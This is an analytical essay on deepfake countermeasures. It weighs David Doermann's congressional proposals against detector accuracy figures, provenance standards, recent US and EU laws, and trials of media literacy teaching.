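| Share of uploads that are fake | Precision at 99.9% accuracy | Precision at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 39% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | 85% |

The last row is plausible. Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. The estimate is rough and covers only widely viewed content, not everything people upload. But if it is roughly right, a platform could avoid most false alarms by checking only the posts that are spreading.

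Checking only suspicious items has a similar effect. Suppose users report 500,000 of the billion uploads, and one in ten of these is fake. The 99.9 per cent detector then catches 49,950 fakes and raises 450 false alarms. The 85 per cent detector catches 42,500 and raises 67,500 false alarms. Its results are a poor basis for deleting anything, but human reviewers could manage the list. The other 50,000 fakes go unchecked because nobody reported them. Doermann's argument is therefore very strong against automatic scanning and deletion, but much weaker against using detectors to help a journalist or moderator who already has a reason to be suspicious.

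Unlike the detector in the example, a real one can make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses how high it must be before an item counts as fake. The best commercial image detector in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* seems to have required a high score. It caught only 71 per cent of the fakes, but 99 per cent of the images it flagged were fake.

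About three in five of the test images were fake, compared with one in 10,000 on the imaginary platform. The published figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of the genuine images. At that rate, it would raise about 10 million false alarms on the platform while catching 71,000 fakes, a precision of less than 1 per cent.

The false-alarm rate can also change drastically depending on which fakes are used to choose a detector's setting. von Stryk and Keuper ran their twelve detectors on 9,115 supposedly genuine smartphone photographs. With its setting chosen using older, GAN-made fakes, one of the more promising detectors wrongly flagged only 0.2 per cent of the photographs, but it would have missed nearly all modern fakes. With its setting chosen using modern fakes, it flagged 39 per cent of the same photographs. Across all twelve detectors, settings chosen using modern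 fakes produced false-alarm rates from 17 to 91 per cent.

No sensible operator would accept those rates, but they are partly a result of the setting the researchers chose, at which misses and false alarms were equally common on the benchmark. At that setting, a detector that is nearly guessing will flag about half of the benchmark's genuine images. A fairer measure is how many fakes a detector catches when it may wrongly flag only 5 per cent of genuine pictures. On NTIRE 2026, none of the twelve caught more than 13.5 per cent. Hardly any of the smartphone photographs came from phones released since 2021, so the study doesn't show how detectors handle pictures from current phones, which process them much more heavily.

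Farid told Scientific American that keeping false alarms low was the hardest part of the job, because people would otherwise ignore the warnings, "like car alarms on the street".

### Provenance and labels

Doermann suggested one alternative, a search engine that matches parts of a picture. Many fake sexual videos put a new face on a real film, so the search could find the original and expose the change. He admitted that this would not be easy at scale. It also works only if the forger reused existing footage, which generators such as Sora 2 make unnecessary.

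Mounir Ibrahim and Sam Gregory argued for provenance, a record attached to a file that shows how it was made and edited. Ibrahim's company, Truepic, sells this technology and belongs to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes an open standard for the records. A camera that follows such a standard computes a hash of each picture as it is taken, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the picture. The camera's software then uses a secret key to sign the hash, together with details such as the time and place. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If someone later alters the picture without updating the record, the hash no longer matches. Editing programs and AI generators can add their own signed entries, so a viewer may learn, for example, that only the sky in a photograph was changed.

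Watermarking, a related technique, puts a hidden signal into the picture itself. Ibrahim told the subcommittee that if generators marked everything they produced, the police could decode the signal and trace an abusive image.

Ibrahim's case rested mainly on genuine pictures. Truepic and Microsoft had used the technology in Ukraine to help partners of the US aid agency document damage to cultural sites and infrastructure, the sort of evidence a hostile government would call fake. Gregory, who has no product to sell, wanted records to show how a file was made but not who made it, because if names were compulsory, a government could use them to hunt down critics. He also warned that a label showing AI use doesn't show intent to deceive.

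William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked Doermann whether Congress could require people to label deepfakes. Doermann answered that the people doing the harm "are not going to follow those rules anyway". Timmons then proposed treating any video as malicious if it lacked the kind of metadata an iPhone attaches. Doermann agreed that this might work in theory, but said it would force individuals to mark their own content, and that metadata could be forged. Camera fingerprints, the faint patterns that a particular sensor leaves in its pictures, could also be forged.

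He was right about all of this, but ordinary metadata is much easier to forge than a signed record. Anyone can rewrite it, and von Stryk and Keuper acknowledge that some of their supposedly genuine photographs could carry copied or false camera details. Forging a signed record requires a trusted key or a flaw in the system that uses it. Removing the record is easier, so its absence proves nothing. Timmons's rule would reject every genuine video recorded on an older phone.

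Even so, provenance can work without the forgers' cooperation. A news agency can sign its photographs, and readers can then check that a picture came from the agency and hasn't been changed since. This directly counters the liar's dividend, but a signature can't show whether the photographer staged the scene. Doermann doesn't seem to have opposed provenance. Speaking just after Ibrahim, he said technology companies should adopt policies against deepfakes "including what we were hearing today".

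Provenance records could also reduce false alarms if enough people used them. If half of the genuine uploads in the earlier example carried valid records and the platform exempted them from checking, the 99.9 per cent detector's precision would rise only from 9 to about 17 per cent. If 99 in every 100 carried them, precision would reach 91 per cent.

It is unclear how close the world is to that in late 2026. At the time of the hearing, Microsoft, Adobe and Stability AI had released products or made commitments, and Qualcomm had built the technology into a phone chip. The tools therefore exist, but these announcements don't show how many files carry a record or how many platforms display it. Pictures taken with a camera that didn't yet support the standard will never have a signed record of their capture.

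Neither technique does much to help the victims of sexual deepfakes, who make up most of the people harmed so far. As Gregory told the subcommittee, it often doesn't matter whether such an image is real or fake, and the image would stay online even with a perfectly accurate label.

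## The laws, platform duties and education he proposes

Doermann told Congress in 2023 that the companies hosting fakes had little reason to remove them, though victims of sexual deepfakes need the images taken down. He has proposed that companies share what they find and delay posts, and called for consent laws, media literacy lessons and more research. He gave most of these ideas only a sentence or two, with no draft bill or budget.

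### Why platforms leave fakes up

Doermann told Burlison that fakes attract clicks, and "that is what is selling ads now". If a fake is legal and nobody can hold the company responsible, he said, it is very difficult to convince the company to do anything. He wanted a "business model" that would make companies want to take fakes down, but didn't describe one.

The legal part of this argument concerns Section 230, a 1996 provision that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. Danielle Citron told the House Intelligence Committee in 2019 that it protected even the operators of revenge porn sites, who encouraged people to post nude photographs of former partners. She proposed limiting the protection to services with reasonable moderation practices. Courts would judge a company's general approach, so one bad decision would not make it liable. Devin Nunes, the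 committee's senior Republican, objected that everything would depend on the definition of "reasonable". Citron replied that courts decide what is reasonable in every negligence case. Twitter defended the existing law, telling Good Morning America that the immunity made it better able to enforce its own policies.

It isn't clear what kind of liability Doermann wants. When Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked in 2019 whether platforms should have the duties of publishers again, Doermann thought it was too late to go back. His answer doesn't rule out Citron's milder plan, but he did not endorse it.

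Large platforms sometimes act without any threat of liability, so advertising can't be the whole explanation. YouTube deleted the slowed-down Pelosi video, and Facebook labelled it and limited its spread. Doermann's argument applies much better to sites that specialise in sexual deepfakes, which have no respectable reputation to protect. The ten leading ones had more than 34 million visits a month in 2023 (Overton, 2023, *Testimony of Spencer Overton*).

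Congress has since addressed this kind of fake in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025 and makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. After a year to prepare, platforms must now remove such an image, and any copies, within 48 hours of a victim's request, according to Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), a notice from the Federal Trade Commission. Victims can report platforms to the commission for missing the deadline. By 20 May 2026, the commission had sent warning letters to a dozen websites.

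The Act largely avoids the problem of unreliable detectors, because the victim identifies the image. But the victim has to find it first, and Gregory told the 2023 hearing how hard it was for individuals to track down every copy. Forty-eight hours is also a long time for an image that is circulating in a school. The Act does not cover a fake speech by a politician.

Regulators have also begun to look at advertising, which is part of Doermann's argument. In September 2026 the commission asked for public comment on whether to act against ad-optimisation practices that may help impersonation scams.

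### Sharing what companies find

Doermann told the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability that technology companies should share what they learn about fakes, as they already do in cybersecurity. At a 2019 hearing, he had explained that people repost the same fake on many platforms, but each copy has a recognisable signature, so companies could link the copies and share one decision about them. Clint Watts gave a good reason for this at the same hearing. He said forgers go to whichever platform is weakest, and the fake spreads from there even if Facebook or Google does a good job.

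Companies can already compute a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone shrinks or compresses a picture. (The hash in a provenance record is designed to change after any alteration.) They can then exchange codes without exchanging the pictures. The commission's notice directs victims to StopNCII.org, which uses this method for intimate images. The victim's own device computes the code, and participating companies look for matches.

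This only finds copies of something a person has already identified. It also works best when everyone agrees about what to remove, as they do with malware. Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, pointed out that the Pelosi video would mean one thing if Russia had posted it and another if *Mad* magazine had published it as satire. A shared list that recorded only that the video was manipulated would not show that difference, and one company's mistake could get a lawful joke removed everywhere. Doermann did not say who would run the exchange, who would settle disputes or whether companies would have to join.

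### Delaying posts

In 2019 Doermann suggested that social media should delay posts, as broadcasters delay live television by 7 or 15 seconds. "There is no reason why things have to be instantaneous," he said. Companies could use the time to decide whether a post needed a label.

Minutes later, Terri Sewell, an Alabama Democrat, asked how long it took to check a single video. Doermann said 15 or 20 minutes with the right hardware, which is at least 60 times the longest delay he had mentioned. The comparison with television is also weak, since a producer watches one channel and only has to notice something obvious, such as a swear word.

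If a platform received a billion uploads a day and used 15 minutes of computer time to check each one, it would need about 10 million machines running continuously. Faster detectors have made checking every upload more practical. At five seconds each, the time Hany Farid mentioned for checking a live call, the same platform would need about 58,000 machines, though false alarms would still be a problem.

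A 15-second delay would hardly affect most users. A 20-minute delay would be a serious problem for someone filming a police shooting or warning neighbours about a fire, and it would make live broadcasting pointless. If Congress required the delay, opponents could argue that it was a prior restraint, a government restriction on speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. A company could choose to delay posts without raising that problem. Doermann said social media "should" do it but didn't specify whether he meant a law.

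Watts proposed a more practical plan, in which platforms would let people post immediately but send any post that suddenly spread fast to human reviewers. His example was a post with 4,000 shares in 10 minutes that then reached 16,000 in 15. This would leave nearly all speech alone and focus on the fakes most likely to mislead the public, but a sexual deepfake passed around one school would never spread fast enough to be reviewed. No major platform seems to have adopted a general delay like the one Doermann suggested.

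### Consent to the use of a face or voice

In his 2023 statement, Doermann asked for "more robust privacy and consent laws" to stop people from using someone's likeness or voice in a deepfake without permission. Nancy Mace noted at the hearing that federal law let victims sue over real intimate images but did not clearly cover deepfakes.

The gap went beyond sexual images. In early 2023, students in Putnam County, New York, made a deepfake of a middle school principal using racist slurs and threatening to bring a machine gun to school. The district disciplined them, but the sheriff's office found that they had committed no crime, Overton wrote. Citron described a different difficulty in the case of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist. In 2018 somebody put Ayyub's face into a sexual video, and other people posted her address or claimed that she was available for sex. Citron said that in America,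 prosecutors probably could not have charged the person who started it, because cyberstalking requires repeated acts by the same person.

The bill closest to Doermann's request is the NO FAKES Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved on 18 June 2026, leaving votes in the full Senate and the House. According to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), the bill would give everyone an intellectual property right in their voice and visual likeness. It would ban distributing unauthorised deepfakes or offering products designed mainly to make them, with exemptions for parody, news and documentaries. Platforms that made no good-faith effort to remove such deepfakes could face penalties of up to $750,000 per work.

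Penalties that large would address Doermann's complaint about incentives, but they might also lead platforms to remove lawful posts. Suppose a post earns a platform $10 in advertising, and leaving it up would bring the maximum penalty if it turned out to be an unauthorised deepfake. Removing it would make financial sense if the chance of that were greater than one in 75,000. The good-faith provision reduces the risk of a penalty, but the platform would still lose very little by deleting a lawful post. NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that the bill created "a dangerous financial incentive" to remove too much. The bill would let users challenge mistaken removals, though NetChoice called that system unworkable. TikTok and YouTube support the bill.

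A property right is also not quite what Doermann asked for. It suits actors and singers, who can license their voices, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA collected more than 16,000 signatures for the bill. It is less suited to a schoolgirl in New Jersey who doesn't want to license anything. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship without targeting the real privacy harms. The TAKE IT DOWN Act seems better suited to those harms, although it covers only intimate images.

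Doermann also made a more ambitious suggestion to Burlison, that platforms could identify the people whose faces appear in a sexual video and make sure they had consented before it spread. This could stop a video before it did any damage. But Doermann didn't discuss how a system meant to protect privacy could also threaten it. A platform would need to recognise almost anyone's face and keep a record of what each person had agreed to.

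### Satire and the First Amendment

Doermann told Congress that striking the right balance between free speech and protection from malicious deepfakes was "essential", but didn't say where the balance lay. At the 2023 hearing, Gerald Connolly imagined a caricaturist using AI to show a politician as the emperor with no clothes, meaning that the man had no merit. The picture would contain nudity and the politician would not have consented, but it is a familiar kind of political comment. Connolly asked whether a plainly pornographic image of the same man would cross a legal line. Overton thought it would, but agreed that lawmakers had to be very careful with satire and parody.

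The TAKE IT DOWN Act handles much of this by covering only computer-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from genuine ones, so it does not cover an obvious cartoon of the emperor. A photorealistic version is harder to classify, and its creator has no formal way to object to a takedown.

Laws against the tools are harder to limit in this way. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, software that undresses people in pictures, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to block the ban. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt thinks people should shun such apps and their users, but he considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional.

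Overton told the hearing that disclosure rules are "much more acceptable" under the First Amendment than complete restrictions. A label adds information and leaves the speech in place. The Supreme Court has held that the Constitution can protect even deliberate lies, but Citron noted in 2019 that governments may punish falsehoods that cause certain kinds of harm, such as defamation.

California's experience supports Overton only in part. The state passed two election deepfake laws in 2024. One restricted deceptive AI content about candidates near an election and allowed parody only with a label. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, challenged it. In October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the law and found that a label of the required size would fill the whole screen of Kohls's video. In August 2025 he struck down that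 law on First Amendment grounds. He also struck down the second law, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, because it conflicted with Section 230. A disclosure rule may be easier to defend than a ban, but courts will still reject one whose label spoils the parody.

The European Union has gone further with labels. Its AI Act requires companies to put machine-readable marks on what their generators produce, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Satirical works need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil them. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies six more months to add the marks for existing generators. The duty to disclose does not apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. It therefore doesn't cover the teenager with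 a laptop whom Doermann worried about, who would probably not comply even if it did.

### Teaching people to check

Doermann put public awareness and digital literacy "first and foremost" among his proposals in 2023, and wanted schools to teach media literacy and critical thinking. In his written statement, he said such programmes help people recognise deepfakes. Speaking to the subcommittee, he instead said people should learn that deepfakes exist and how to avoid spreading them.

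The spoken version is much easier to defend. Gregory thought it unreasonable to expect people to spot good fakes, and cited research showing that people cannot accurately identify cloned speech, do not recognise artificial faces and are poor at noticing face swaps.

Checking where something came from is a more durable skill than spotting visual errors, and Doermann gave an example in 2019. He had seen a surreal picture of the sky before a tornado in Maryland and assumed it was an old photograph from the Midwest. Through a reverse image search and further research, he found that it was genuine and had been taken very near his home.

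Doermann knew most people wouldn't go to the trouble of checking information themselves. He imagined a button on every post and video message that would show where an item came from and whether any organisation had vetted it. Denny Heck, a Washington Democrat, described a relative who had shared a false claim about congressional pensions without looking at Snopes, a fact-checking site. Doermann replied that if the information came attached to the message, nobody would have to look for it. This seems right for people who share carelessly, but Heck had also pointed out that someone with a political motive could attack Snopes.

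Two trials in the Indian state of Bihar suggest that the amount of teaching matters. In a field experiment with 1,224 participants, published in 2021, Sumitra Badrinathan gave some adults an hour of training at home during the 2019 Indian election and compared them with people who had none. On average, the training did not significantly improve their ability to identify misinformation. Supporters of the ruling party became worse at identifying false stories that suited their side.

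Badrinathan and three colleagues reported much better results in 2025 from a four-month course for schoolchildren, which they tested with about 13,500 students in 583 villages. The course made students significantly better at telling true information from false and less reliant on unreliable sources. The improvement was still there four months later and extended to political claims, although the course was mainly about health. The students' parents also improved.

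The second trial is encouraging for Doermann's proposal, as long as schools teach media literacy as a course and not in a single assembly. The trials differed in the participants' ages as well as the length of the teaching, so they don't prove that length made the difference. Neither tested whether people could deal with deepfakes, and people who judge a claim correctly in a survey may still share it.

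Badly designed lessons could also add to the liar's dividend, because students who learn only that any video might be fake may believe a politician who dismisses a real one as fake. Citron told the 2019 hearing that schools should teach this danger too, so that people become "skeptical without being nihilistic".

Doermann did not say which age groups he had in mind, how much teaching they needed or who would pay. Watts was most worried about older people, who came to social media late and whom a school programme would not reach. University at Buffalo's *UB AI expert David Doermann testifies before Congress on threat of deepfakes* (2023) describes a centre at Doermann's university that develops tools to help older adults and children spot online deception.

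### Research

When Connolly asked what to fund to protect against deepfakes, Doermann named work on explaining AI decisions and on trust and safety, but did not mention better detectors. His written statement also asked for money to counter the misuse of deepfakes. He gave no amounts, and "trust and safety" could cover many kinds of work.

Explanations would be useful in detection too. Doermann told Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, in 2019 that a major part of MediFor was reporting exactly what someone had done to a picture. Adding a flower beside a person matters much less than replacing the person's face, and a judge or moderator needs to know which happened, which a score alone doesn't show. Researchers would have to test the explanations as well as the verdicts, since the explanations could be as unreliable as a chatbot's.

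Doermann also favoured publishing detection research and tools. When Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, asked whether the algorithms that create deepfakes should be open source, Doermann replied mainly about MediFor. He said adversaries would learn from the programme's work anyway, and that the public needed the tools. He later complained to Burlison that forgers adapt to each new detector, but did not say whether this had changed his mind about publishing them.
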